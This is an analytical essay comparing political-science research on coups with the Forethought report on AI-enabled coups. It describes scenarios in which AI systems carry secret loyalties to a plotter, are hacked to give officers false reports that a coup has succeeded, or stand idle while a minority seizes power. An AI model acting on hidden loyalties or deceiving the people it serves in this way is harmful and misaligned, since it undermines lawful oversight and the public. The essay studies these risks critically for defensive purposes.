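# What Research on Coups Says About AI-Enabled Seizures of Power

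## What a coup is, and the claim that AI removes the need for accomplices

A coup d'état is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other members of a state's elite to unseat the person who governs it. It differs from a revolution, which large numbers of ordinary people carry out, and from a civil war, in which an armed movement fights the state from outside. Coups need fewer people than either, but they have always needed some. Somebody has to arrest the president and hold the broadcasting station, the units outside the plot have to stay in their barracks, and the ministries and power stations have to keep working for the new ruler afterward.

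Since 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that AI could end this dependence on other people. They say a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company could use loyal AI systems to do the work of soldiers and officials, and so take over a country with few or no helpers. Research on coups is directly relevant because political scientists have spent decades studying why people join a coup, stand aside or obey the winner.

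### Which events count as coups

Before 2011, researchers who wanted to count coups had to choose among lists that disagreed. Powell and Thyne (2011) compared fourteen of them in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. Half of the lists included only coups by soldiers or security forces, others also included those by mercenaries or any "organized factions", and several never specified which tactics make an event a coup. Powell and Thyne rejected roughly 810 of the 1,259 reported coups that they had to check by hand.

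Powell and Thyne's own definition takes a middle course, and they still use it when they update their data. A coup attempt is illegal and overt, it comes from "the military or other elites within the state apparatus", and it aims to remove the chief executive. Nepalese police who revolted over their food rations therefore committed a mutiny, not a coup attempt, since nobody challenged the prime minister. Thailand's General Anupong did not attempt a coup in 2008 when he bluntly advised the prime minister to step down, because he broke no law. Plots and rumours don't count, because nobody has yet moved to take power and because governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression. A coup attempt need not involve bloodshed. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that standard, the Soviet hardliners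 who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed.

The condition about perpetrators matters most for AI. Civilians inside the government qualify. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. A list limited to soldiers would omit him and probably make coups look more successful than they are. An event with foreign help still qualifies if local insiders carry out the overthrow, so Iran in 1953 counts as a coup despite the CIA's part in it, but the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 does not. The definition excludes rebels, protesters and lone assassins from outside the state.

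A company executive also falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition. If the head of an AI developer overthrew a government with a robot army, their dataset would not include the event, even if it looked like a coup to observers. An executive who worked mainly through ministers or officers might bring the event within the definition, as the CIA's Iranian partners did for the coup in Iran. A general who used the same robots would count even if he acted alone, because the definition depends on the perpetrators' position in the state and sets no minimum number of them.

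In a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, a sitting leader illegally removes the remaining limits on his or her power, for instance by closing the legislature. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 such events from their list of candidate coups, because a leader cannot unseat himself. In one of them, the Syrian premier Khaled el-Azm, who had come to office by an ordinary vote of confidence, tried in 1962 to take powers beyond those the constitution gave him.

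Executive aggrandizement is slower and usually legal. An elected leader weakens the checks on the office one at a time, by changing the courts, the election rules or the ownership of the press, and there may be no single day when democracy clearly ended. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo popularized the term in a 2016 article on democratic backsliding, the broader term for the decay of democracy from within.

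Rulers know that a coup is most likely to come from their own armed forces. Coup-proofing is what they do to make a coup harder to organise or less likely to succeed. A ruler may put relatives in command of troops or move officers around before they build a following. A ruler may also divide armed force among rival organisations that can block one another, which scholars call counterbalancing.

### The Forethought report

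Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of very advanced AI, published the most developed version of the AI argument, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), in April 2025. The paper uses "coup" more broadly than the 2011 dataset does. It names three kinds of likely perpetrator: leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state, and military officials. Only the military officials clearly fall within the coup data, because a head of state would be staging a self-coup and a private executive is not part of the state.

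Their argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, public administration and cyber offence, and that can also run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They say the systems of April 2025 fell far short of this. They make no claim about how many people would want to seize power, only about what such people could do.

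Davidson and colleagues estimate the size of the imagined AI workforce from computing power. They use a forecast from the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company might own the equivalent of 10⁸ Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second and is in use 40% of the time, the company would have roughly 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computation run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the company could run between one million and ten billion human-equivalent copies. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible, but they assume, rather than show, that AI would get as much out of each operation as a brain does. They add that a system thinking ten times faster than a person, and working around the clock, would do a month's thinking in a day.

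Three risk factors then turn capability into danger.

An AI system has *singular loyalty* if it openly obeys one leader or small group over the law and institutions. Davidson and colleagues do not expect this by default, because they foresee pressure for systems that obey the law and ethical norms, and close scrutiny of any system used by the military or the government. But they worry that leaders already have legitimate authority and an obvious interest in obedient systems, that nobody knows how to write rules for cases where law, orders and ethics conflict, and that scrutiny weakens in a war or an emergency. In one of their scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority.

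A *secret loyalty* is a disposition deliberately hidden in an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner. The most likely culprit is an executive at an AI developer. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, he could instruct one generation to build the same loyalty into the next, until a descendant controls weapons. Tests the military runs when it buys a system might then come years too late. The technology of 2025 did not allow this. Davidson and colleagues grant that any deception developers could train into a model at the time was basic and easy to discover, and that it would have been very difficult for an insider to corrupt a prominent system unnoticed.

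*Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. The number of leading developers could shrink if each generation costs more to build, if a state takes over AI development, or if AI speeds up its own improvement. Inside a developer, management could restrict dangerous capabilities to a few senior people and replace the researchers who now need access to do their jobs. The value of a lead would depend heavily on the speed of progress. Davidson's estimate, then unpublished, was a 40% chance that the first four months after AI research is fully automated would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates, about the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. If that estimate is far too high, a lead of a few months is an ordinary commercial advantage.

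The three reinforce one another. An executive with openly obedient AI researchers can have them build secret loyalties into new AI systems, and a president with a better AI adviser than anyone else has can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army.

Davidson and colleagues sort the resulting takeovers into two groups. The first, coups that use military AI, has four routes: a command structure that gives one person's orders too much weight, secret loyalties in military systems, the hacking of those systems, and the rapid, secret construction of a private force. The first three require the state's military to have already deployed autonomous systems widely. The second group, conventional coups and backsliding, does not require robots. AI might raise the background risk by causing unemployment and political turmoil, or by giving a government cheap labour to watch and prosecute its opponents.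 It might also help an attempt directly with strategy, propaganda and control of what officers hear. They leave out three further possibilities, including a company that outgrows the state and buys most of what can be owned. Such a company might never break the law, so its rise would not meet the 2011 definition, which requires illegality, but they still class it as a possible path to an AI-enabled coup.

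The short scenarios with which they illustrate all this show how far the AI usage of "coup" has moved from the academic one.

| Scenario | Who takes power | A coup under the 2011 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| The director of a single state AI project has secretly loyal combat robots surround the White House | An appointed official | Probably, as a civilian elite within the state |
| A president hacks the army's robots and disbands the legislature | The sitting head of state | No: a self-coup |
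| A chief executive builds a drone army when the government tries to break up his company | A private citizen | No: an outsider |
| A head of state wins landslides with AI help, invokes emergency powers and dissolves the legislature | The sitting head of state | No: a self-coup after aggrandizement |
| Officers hack the AI adviser that most military personnel use, and have it report that the coup has already succeeded | Military officials | Yes |

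Coup data would include at most two of the five. Any figure for how often coups happen or succeed therefore covers only a minority of the events that Davidson and colleagues fear. Evidence on the rest must come from elsewhere, especially from research on self-coups and backsliding.

### What the report took from political science

The footnotes contain a fair amount of political science, though the citations do very unequal work.

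Three of these works support part of the argument. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) is cited for the opening premise that even dictators rely on others to keep power. The whole argument about AI as a substitute for people depends on that premise, yet it gets only a footnote with no discussion, perhaps because hardly anyone disputes it.

Davidson and colleagues cite Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which explains coups by what soldiers expect other soldiers to do, in three places. One citation is for the claim that soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and another is for the claim that coups often succeed by appearing to have already succeeded. These are different mechanisms, and Davidson and colleagues use both without choosing between them. If conscience is what stops soldiers, then replacing them with machines that have no conscience removes the obstacle.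 If soldiers decide by guessing who will win, then a usurper who could bluff well never faced much of an obstacle, and the more pressing danger is AI that makes the bluff more convincing.

The third is Erica De Bruin's 2020 book on how rulers prevent coups. They take from it three African cases in which very small bands of soldiers overthrew a government, and argue from them that a plotter would not need to automate a whole army. The argument needs this step, since otherwise the danger would begin only with an almost fully robotic force. But these headcounts include only the people who carried out the coup, and don't explain why everyone else in uniform let it happen.

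A second tier of sources supports the argument about backsliding. Taeko Hiroi and Sawa Omori found in 2013 that coups cluster in regimes that mix democracy with autocracy, and Davidson and colleagues build on this finding. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens than governments that rely on taxes, and a government that relied on taxing AI companies might also become less accountable. A democracy could then slide into the mixed category where coups are common. This argument is plausible, but its middle step is an analogy between oil revenue and AI taxes, which Hiroi and Omori's data cannot support. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman's *Backsliding* (2021) provides the cases of Venezuela, Hungary and Poland, and a link between polarisation and democratic decay.

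The paper makes little use of the other scholars it cites. It takes a single count of past coups from Powell and Thyne, and two notes cite Bermeo as further reading. One footnote cites both Samuel Huntington and Peter Feaver, who wrote two of the standard works on why armies obey civilians, for the claim that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal and expect others to do so. The paper doesn't discuss how either of them explained that loyalty, or whether the explanation would apply to a machine.

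The acknowledgements thank De Bruin, Hiroi and Kaufman for comments, so specialists did see the work, which is more than most writing on AI risk can claim. The reference list nonetheless has some conspicuous gaps:

- Edward Luttwak, whose handbook of 1968 describes the coup as the capture of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use against the rest
- Samuel Finer, the classic author on why armies intervene in politics
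- James Quinlivan, who described coup-proofing in the Middle East
- Barbara Geddes, who showed that different types of dictatorship break down in different ways
- Sheena Greitens, who studied how dictators design their secret police

Quinlivan and Greitens both wrote about rulers who distrust their own security forces and organise them accordingly. An AI-enabled usurper would have the same problem with machines, as would any government trying to guard against one. Their work is therefore relevant, although omitting it is not an error in itself, and De Bruin's book covers some of the same material as Quinlivan.

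Research on coups can show that usurpers needed people, but no political science supports the decisive step of the argument, which is that AI could replace those people. That step is a forecast about technology, and Davidson and colleagues argue for it with estimates of computing power.

### Other analyses of AI and power grabs

Much of the other writing comes from the same small group of people. Hadshar (2025), one of the three who wrote the Forethought report, also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It widens the subject from coups to any route by which a few people might gain unchecked power over everyone else. The profile first appeared in the same month as the report, and she updated it in December 2025. Her forum post introducing it, *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, calls it one of the only write-ups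 of the overall risk. The profile starts with the economic argument that automation lowers the value of human labour, gives small groups large AI workforces, and may give one developer a huge advantage. Its opening figures cover income, wealth and elections, but not past seizures of power. 80,000 Hours grades the profile's depth as exploratory but ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

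A companion page, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, deals with seizures of power more directly. It recommends, for example, that military AI should need several independent authorisations before taking any extreme action, which resembles the old practice of dividing armed force. Its reading list begins with the Forethought report by Davidson and colleagues, followed by a podcast, a career guide, an article on stable totalitarianism and a paper on AI models with hidden behaviour. A reader who starts there first meets coup research in the report's footnotes. If those footnotes contain a mistake, the reader is unlikely to find it corrected in the related work.

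### Three kinds of cooperation

Davidson and colleagues write in their abstract of "eliminating the need to gain human supporters for a coup". The phrase covers three needs, which arise at different times and involve different people. A usurper needs *participation*, meaning active help in carrying out the seizure. He needs *acquiescence*, the decision of armed units and officials outside the plot not to resist. Afterwards he needs *compliance*, the continuing work and obedience of the officials, workers and citizens he depends on to govern. AI might meet one of these needs without meeting the others. A president with a thousand obedient drones has all the participants he wants, but may still face a human army that has not decided whether to resist.

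The claim about participation is that AI systems could do everything the active plotters used to do, so a tiny group or a single person could carry out the seizure. Davidson and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim, that one person could do it with no support from any other human. First, however, three of their four military routes begin with autonomous systems already in wide service, and putting them there takes many engineers, testers and procurement officers. Those people are not accomplices, since they know of no plot, but the seizure depends on their work and any of them might notice signs of a plot. Second, if the active core of past coups was usually small, shrinking it to one person changes less than it seems to, except that a lone plotter has nobody who can betray him.

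The claim about acquiescence has two versions that are easily confused. In the first, machines that obey the usurper have replaced most of the armed forces, so no human commander is left whose decision could matter. In the second, human units remain, and AI helps the usurper keep them from intervening by disabling their equipment, cutting their communications or persuading them that the matter is already settled. The officers who hack the military's AI adviser belong to the second version, because they still need human cooperation and have found a new way to obtain it by fraud. Davidson and colleagues list the usual reasons why forces do not intervene: fear of bloodshed, intimidation, political pressure, real or apparent popular support, confusion and inertia. These all concern how people decide, so the existing research on soldiers applies almost unchanged to the second version. For the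 first, the question is whose orders the other machines follow.

The claim about compliance is that a new ruler could replace the people who refuse to work for him. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force, and in time he could dispense even with the supporters who helped him to power. This would require far more from the technology than the other two claims do. Seizing power may take only enough machines to replace a few battalions, but governing takes a civil service, a power grid, hospitals, food and transport. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. But somebody would still have to build the robots first, and a new ruler needs these services the morning after he takes power. A leader already in office can start replacing people before he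 seizes power. His officials comply from the start, and he can swap the reluctant ones for loyal AI systems one office at a time, including at the electoral commission, long before he does anything a court would call illegal.

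## How soldiers decide which side to take

A usurper needs officers outside the plot to go along with the coup, and most of them learn of it only once it has started. They have a few hours and poor information to choose between two groups that both claim the right to give them orders. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that officers mainly try to work out what other officers will do, and then do the same.

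### Battle, vote or coordination game

Edward Luttwak's handbook treats a coup as a kind of battle, in which speed, secrecy and tactical skill decide the result. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a historian's review of Singh's book, explains why Singh disagrees. The two sides in a coup belong to the same country and usually the same army. Both want to govern the country afterward, so they avoid heavy force, and the side that seems to be losing tends to surrender or run.

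A second view is that a coup works like a vote among officers, and the plotters win if enough of their colleagues agree with them. One historian of Nazi Germany told Orbach that the failed attempt to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 was the country's last ballot, with only generals voting. But most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took.

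Singh treats a coup as a *coordination game*, a situation in which each actor's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. In traffic, for example, it hardly matters which side of the road people use as long as they all use the same one. Officers do care who governs, so Singh's formal model is the game economists call the battle of the sexes, as Beth Rabinowitz explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In that game, two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different places, and each would rather go to the other's choice than go alone to their own.

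An officer has selfish reasons to join the winning side, because the losers may face prison or execution. He may also dread a fight within his own army. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh described officers who preferred one side but backed the other when it started to win, because they did not want to drag the country into bloodshed. He thinks they have in mind the Spanish Civil War, which began with a coup that neither succeeded nor collapsed.

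If this is right, the plotters' main task is to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. That would explain why they so often try to seize the radio station. A broadcast reaches every barracks at once, and each listener knows that the others are listening too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Singh takes the idea largely from the political scientist Michael Chwe, according to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*. A rumour that reaches each officer separately has a weaker effect because officers can't tell whether the others have heard it or believe it.

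Singh argues that plotters who control the transmitter also need the right message. A speech about the justice of the cause does little, but a plausible claim that the important commanders have already joined can become true because others believe it. He blames a garbled message for the failure of Hugo Chávez's widely supported coup attempt in Venezuela. Plotters can also create this belief in a meeting. On episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Tom Davidson describes a tactic from the book in which a plotter gathers the senior commanders and announces that all of them have agreed. Nobody objects, and each takes the others' silence as consent.

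### What the data show about rank

Singh closely studied seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and one in the Soviet Union. For the worldwide data, he sorted attempts by their leaders' rank. Coups from the top usually involve generals. Majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle, and anyone from private to captain may lead one from the bottom. Of the 471 attempts, 238 (about half) succeeded, and 197 came from the middle or the bottom. The higher the leaders' rank, the more likely the attempt was to succeed.

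*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar pattern in a separate dataset of 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. It sorted plotters by political position instead of rank. An "elite officer" belongs to the ruling circle, for instance as chief of staff or a member of a junta, and everyone else is a "combat officer". Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%. Of the coups led by combat officers, 49 had a general among the plotters, so political position and rank are different measures.

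Singh's explanation is that a general can call meetings and use his connections, and that colleagues believe him when he says the army is with him. A captain lacks these advantages and has to use guns to make his claim credible. But Sutton (2016), in a review of Singh's *Seizing Power*, points out that high rank might also bring more troops. The data cannot fully separate the two explanations. Colonels are closest to the soldiers and tanks but do worse than generals, which somewhat supports Singh. However, a general can also order a colonel to move his tanks, and the colonel may obey out of habit rather than because he expects the general to win.

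All such success rates are also hard to interpret because people attempt coups when they think they have a chance, so the attempts in the data are not a fair sample of possible coups. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups and self-coups, models the decision to attempt a coup together with its outcome, and finds that the expected chance of success strongly affects whether anyone tries. If captains acted only when desperate and generals waited for a good moment, their success rates would differ even if rank itself made no difference.

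### A rule for choosing sides

A little algebra shows how much Singh's argument asks of an officer's motives. Suppose he must either join the coup or stay loyal. He gains *w* if he backs the winner and loses *l* if he backs the loser. If he joins, he also pays a cost *d* for taking part in something he dislikes, whether or not it works. He believes the coup will succeed with probability *p*. His expected payoffs are then:

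- Joining: *pw* − (1 − *p*)*l* − *d*
- Staying loyal: (1 − *p*)*w* − *pl*

Joining is better when the first line exceeds the second, which simplifies to

*p* > 1/2 + *d* / (2(*w* + *l*))

If *w* + *l* is 10 and *d* is 2, an officer who dislikes the coup joins once he thinks its chance of success is above 0.6. An officer with no opinion about the coup joins at anything above 0.5. If the stakes, *w* + *l*, rise to 100 and the dislike stays at 2, the threshold falls to 0.51 and the officer's politics barely matter. If his dislike is as great as the stakes, the threshold is 1 and he never joins, even when he is certain the plotters will win. Singh's claim that ideology hardly counts therefore depends on most officers caring much more about ending up on the winning side than about who wins.

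The rule leaves out a third option, which is to wait. Many officers probably wait, and this helps the plotters when a coup meets no early resistance.

Officers watch one another, and they differ in how many others must move before they will join a coup. Suppose an army has ten units, and one is committed to the plot and moves first. Eight others are willing to follow, but one waits until two units have moved, another until three have, and so on up to the last, which waits for nine. The outcome then depends on the tenth unit. If it holds back, only one unit has moved, so none of the eight joins and the coup fails. If it moves, the count reaches two, which brings in a third unit, then a fourth, until all ten have joined. The same opinions among the officers of the other eight units can therefore lead to either outcome.

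If the tenth unit is automated and obeys the plotter, it moves without estimating anyone's chances, and the nine human or mixed units end up in a coup that would otherwise have stopped at the first. This is one way a small amount of loyal AI could matter a great deal.

A machine that never joins can matter as much. Suppose the tenth unit moves, but an automated unit that always refuses has replaced the one that would have joined once five others had. The count climbs to five and stops, because the next unit won't join until six have. The army is then split in half, which is the outcome Singh's officers most want to avoid. If the automated unit had instead replaced the one that would have joined after two, the coup would have stalled with two units.

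### Madrid and Moscow

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 members of Spain's Civil Guard stormed the lower house of parliament while it was voting on a new prime minister. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. The other regional commanders had to decide whether to follow him. The plotters had claimed that King Juan Carlos was on their side, and for several hours this was hard to disprove. The king telephoned the commanders, and after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to uphold the constitution. Milans del Bosch withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered later that day.

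Each commander learned from the telephone calls what the king wanted, and from the broadcast that all the others knew it too, so anyone who still hoped the rest of the army would rise had to give up that hope. This fits Singh's theory well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that these officers did what the king told them because they thought they owed him obedience.

The Soviet coup plotters of August 1991 had nearly every advantage, including the support of the senior military leadership. A coup from the very top should have looked unstoppable, so Singh chose the case as the one where his theory was least likely to hold. The plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev but did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced them. At their televised press conference, the hands of their nominal leader, Gennady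 Yanayev, visibly shook.

Yeltsin's side was militarily much weaker. According to Orbach, it won through a misinformation campaign that persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men and that officers and soldiers were abandoning them in great numbers. The plotters came to believe something similar. They were almost certain that their troops would not obey, so they called off the assault on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterward.

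The case shows that defenders, like plotters, can bluff. What the troops would have done is less clear. If they would have refused to fire on a crowd, then the plotters judged the situation correctly, and conscience explains part of the outcome that Singh attributes to expectations.

### Evidence against the theory

In Turkey in 2016, rebel soldiers did much of what Singh's theory seems to require. They took over the state broadcaster as well as CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*, and announced that they were in control. President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, all the major opposition parties condemned the coup, and it failed. Orbach concludes that Singh overrates the single broadcast and underrates civilians in the street. He argues that neither side can silence the other in a country with many television channels and social media.

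No coup could count against Singh's theory if the plotters' message were judged good whenever they won and poor whenever they lost. A defender of Singh would face this problem in replying that Erdoğan sent the more convincing signal. The Strategy Bridge's review finds a similar case in Singh's own chapters. The Ghanaian plotters of 1967 controlled the broadcasts and confused the senior commanders, and Singh presents their near success as support for his view. But the attempt ended when mid-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which Rabinowitz takes as evidence that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

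Orbach's other two cases come from before 1950, when Singh's data begin. In Germany in July 1944, conspirators assured other officers that the whole army had joined them, and for a few hours some believed it. Once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, even supporters of the plot began to abandon it. Both sides had assumed from the start that German soldiers would not follow a coup against a living Hitler. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of the city centre, and undecided commanders showed signs of joining them until Emperor Hirohito demanded that the army put the rebellion down, which made it impossible for anyone with influence to support the rebels.

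German and Japanese officers watched one another, but their shared beliefs about Hitler or the emperor determined what they expected other officers to do. This suggests that ideology can matter a lot even when no officer acts on his own.

### Coordination when nobody is sure

The ten-unit example assumes that officers know how many others have moved. In a real coup, each officer has a slightly different and slightly wrong idea of this. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme worked out in 1993 how to analyse games in which players have such imperfect information, called global games, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the method to attacks on currencies in 1998. It also applies quite easily to coups.

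The plotters need some share *s* of the officers to join. If every officer knows *s* exactly, there may be two stable outcomes, one where everyone joins because they expect the others to and one where nobody joins. But suppose each officer has only his own estimate of *s*, with a small error. An officer whose estimate leaves him exactly undecided can't tell whether his colleagues' estimates are higher or lower than his, so as far as he knows, any share of them, from none to all, is equally likely to join. The chance that at least *s* of them join is therefore 1 − *s*. With the earlier threshold of 0.6, he joins only if 1 − *s* is above 0.6, so the coup succeeds if it needs less than 40% of the officers and fails if it needs more.

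In this model, dislike of the coup matters more than Singh's interviews suggest. If *d* rises from 2 to 5, the individual threshold rises to 0.75, and the plotters can win only if they need less than a quarter of the officers. Every officer might then truthfully report that he followed the expected winner, even though the coup's unpopularity had helped decide who that was. This is one way to reconcile Singh's interviews with Orbach's cases, though no one has measured *w*, *l* or *d* in a real army.

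More recent formal work treats officers as unequal in influence. *When Coups Win*, a 2026 working paper by Capozza, models a coup as a coordination problem among elites, whose weight comes from their arms, their command and their closeness to power. Having more people on a side makes no difference in this model. Capozza also argues that the success rate of coups mostly reflects how much risk plotters will accept, which would explain why it stays near one half, and that the rate is highest for the actors with the least firepower. If that holds up, it is evidence against Sutton's suggestion that rank is a proxy for troops.

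### One adviser for the whole army

The scenario by Davidson and colleagues, in which plotters use a hacked AI adviser, applies Singh's theory almost directly. Several companies sell AI advisers to the army, but most personnel use the best one. During a confrontation with a foreign power, high-ranking officials who think the civilian government is endangering the country use the hacked adviser to tell everyone at once that their coup has broad military support and is already complete. They then occupy the main government buildings, and nobody in the army seriously resists.

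The adviser differs from a radio station in ways that help the plotters. A doubtful colonel can ask it which brigades have joined and get a detailed, false reply. He has also relied on it before and found it right. It might even overcome the problem that defeated the Turkish rebels, because officers who see the president on a screen may ask the same adviser whether the video is real.

The AI system's advice is private, however, so each officer has to guess what the others have heard. He can guess fairly well if he knows that they all use the same system. But if it falsely tells two commanders that the other has already joined the coup, they can discover this by telephoning each other. The plotters would have to control those calls as well, and Davidson and colleagues mention hacking military communications as a separate possibility.

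Whether the adviser's message sways officers depends largely on how likely they think a false report is. Suppose a colonel thinks there is a 30% chance that the coup has enough support to succeed, and that the adviser would report such support 95% of the time if it existed. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser would report support that didn't exist, the message raises his estimate to about 80%, above the 60% threshold for joining. If he puts the chance of a false report at 50%, his estimate rises only to about 45%, and he stays loyal. The message no longer persuades him to join once he puts that chance above roughly 27%. An army might raise its officers' suspicion to that level by regularly reminding them that the adviser could be compromised.

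However, suspicion is a weaker defence than this calculation implies. A colonel who is sure that the report is false may still join if he expects his colleagues to believe it. A second source would protect the army if officers consulted it and knew that others did too. The scenario already includes several suppliers, so buying from more than one company would not be enough if nearly everyone still asked the same system. Chris Edmond's 2013 model of propaganda and regime change, in which a government misleads its citizens about its strength, supports a similar conclusion. In the model, more sources of information make the deception harder to sustain, unless controlling many of them is little harder than controlling one, as is the case with a single adviser that has thousands of users.

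The plotters in this story are also senior officials, who have the highest success rate in the historical data, so the AI adviser may only improve odds that are already good. It would make more difference to a group of technical officers with access to hacking tools but no standing in the army, because it could give them the credibility that Singh says low-ranking plotters lack.

### Ten percent loyal, ninety percent idle

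In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a plotter would struggle if AI systems were as varied in their loyalties as people are. Davidson disagreed. He said it would be enough for 10% of the systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, because the 90% would not stop the 10% from creating a fait accompli.

Davidson has argued that a tenth of a human army could seize the main buildings, frighten key commanders into silence and create the impression of general support, even if most of the remaining soldiers preferred the old government. But he accepts that a plotter with a third of the army would lose if the other two thirds supported the incumbent and all of them knew they were the majority.

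These two claims rest on different mechanisms. The human 90% stand aside because of what they believe, and a broadcast by the king or a rumour that the plotters' troops are deserting can change their minds within hours. The automated 90% in Davidson's example stand aside because somebody designed them to, so the plotter doesn't have to persuade them and nobody else can. These units are no longer in a coordination game, and the outcome depends on how many forces will act on each side.

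Having 10% of the force certain to join gives plotters a real but modest advantage. In the global game above, plotters won over an all-human army if they needed less than 40% of it. If a tenth of the force always joins and the rest still choose as before, the limit rises to 46% (a tenth, plus 40% of the other nine tenths). Davidson's conclusion depends mainly on the other 90% staying idle. With no other armed force in the country, that leaves the plotters unopposed, so 5% would work just as well.

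Even a few AI systems that resist a coup could change its result. Suppose that 10 units in 100 are loyal to the plotter, 70 stay idle and 20 defend the lawful government. The plotter then faces a force twice the size of his own, plus any human police or reserves willing to fight. Some coups have succeeded with tiny forces, but those forces relied on the hesitation of people who could have crushed them, and a unit that always resists would not hesitate. Human officers who see it resisting may also conclude that the coup could still fail.

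For this reason, what ordinary AI systems do by default matters as much as the loyalty of the corrupted ones. Doing nothing favours whoever moves first in a coup, even though it is a cautious way to avoid many other kinds of mistake. The other obvious defaults each have a weakness that depends on who is trying to seize power.

| What most military AI does in a crisis | If generals move against the president | If the president moves against the legislature |
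|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The generals win unless other forces resist | The president wins unless other forces resist |
| Obeys the president | It defends him | It helps him |
| Obeys the usual military chain of command | It follows the generals in charge, including any who are plotting | The generals decide, unless the president commands it directly |
| Judges for itself and defends the constitution | It resists, if it judges correctly | It resists, if it judges correctly |

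The last row looks best, but plotters could still bluff in another way. Singh told Democracy Paradox that coup leaders now commonly claim that the president was attacking democracy and that they are defending it. A system built to protect the constitution would have to recognize when such claims are false during the crisis, possibly while the plotters feed it false information. Davidson and colleagues raise the same worry about legal arguments. A leader with enough computing power could search for one that makes the military's systems cooperate, including a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. They also expect armies to be reluctant to let machines refuse orders at all.

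Instead of standing idle or fighting, a military AI system could refuse the order and immediately report it to several authorities, such as the courts, the legislature and other commanders. A false alarm would do much less harm than a mistaken decision to fight. The report would also give human officers a shared signal, as the king's broadcast did in Spain. But it would help only if enough people or machines could still act on it.

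Fixed dispositions would also make it easier for a plotter to predict who would support him. A general who sounds out his colleagues risks betrayal, and they may not act on the day as they said they would. Copies of one AI system are likely to behave alike, so somebody with private access to a copy could test its reaction to a crisis many times without alerting anyone. Davidson and colleagues note that a reliable way to tell which systems would support a coup would make staging one much less risky. The tests could also deter a plotter if they showed that most of the army's systems would resist him.

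## How few people a coup needs

The claim that a plotter doesn't need to automate a whole army is based on the three African coups that Davidson and colleagues took from De Bruin's book. Edward Luttwak gives the best-known explanation of how so few people can bring down a government.

### Luttwak's theory

In *Coup d'État*, the revised edition of his 1968 handbook, Luttwak (2016) explains how plotters can use a small part of the state to remove the government while the rest stays passive. Officials and soldiers in a modern state are used to obeying whoever holds the office above them, so plotters who reach the top of a hierarchy don't need its members' support as long as those members keep following orders as usual.

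Luttwak's theory depends on passivity as much as Singh's does, though Singh argues against Luttwak's view of coups as battles. Luttwak calls guns an aid to persuasion and thinks coups rarely succeed when the plotters use them much.

Luttwak's theory applies only to some countries. A 1969 Kirkus review of the book lists four preconditions: economic backwardness, political participation confined to a few people, centralised government, and substantial freedom from foreign control. The Worthy House, a book review site, explains the reasoning. By a "backward" country Luttwak means one where few people share in power, whatever its income. A country too poor to have a bureaucracy has no state apparatus for plotters to capture. In a modern Western state, power is too widely spread to seize quickly, and a sophisticated bureaucracy is unlikely to take orders from people who have just broken the rules.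 The 2016 edition adds that even stable democracies may become vulnerable after prolonged economic distress.

Most of these conditions concern how the rest of the country will react, and AI could change that reaction. A ministry run by AI systems that obey anyone with the right credentials would be closer to Luttwak's obedient machine than one staffed by lawyers would be, and it could give a rich democracy one of the weaknesses he found in poorer states.

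### Gabon, Dahomey and Ghana

According to Davidson and colleagues, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in 1963, 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only 10 soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981.

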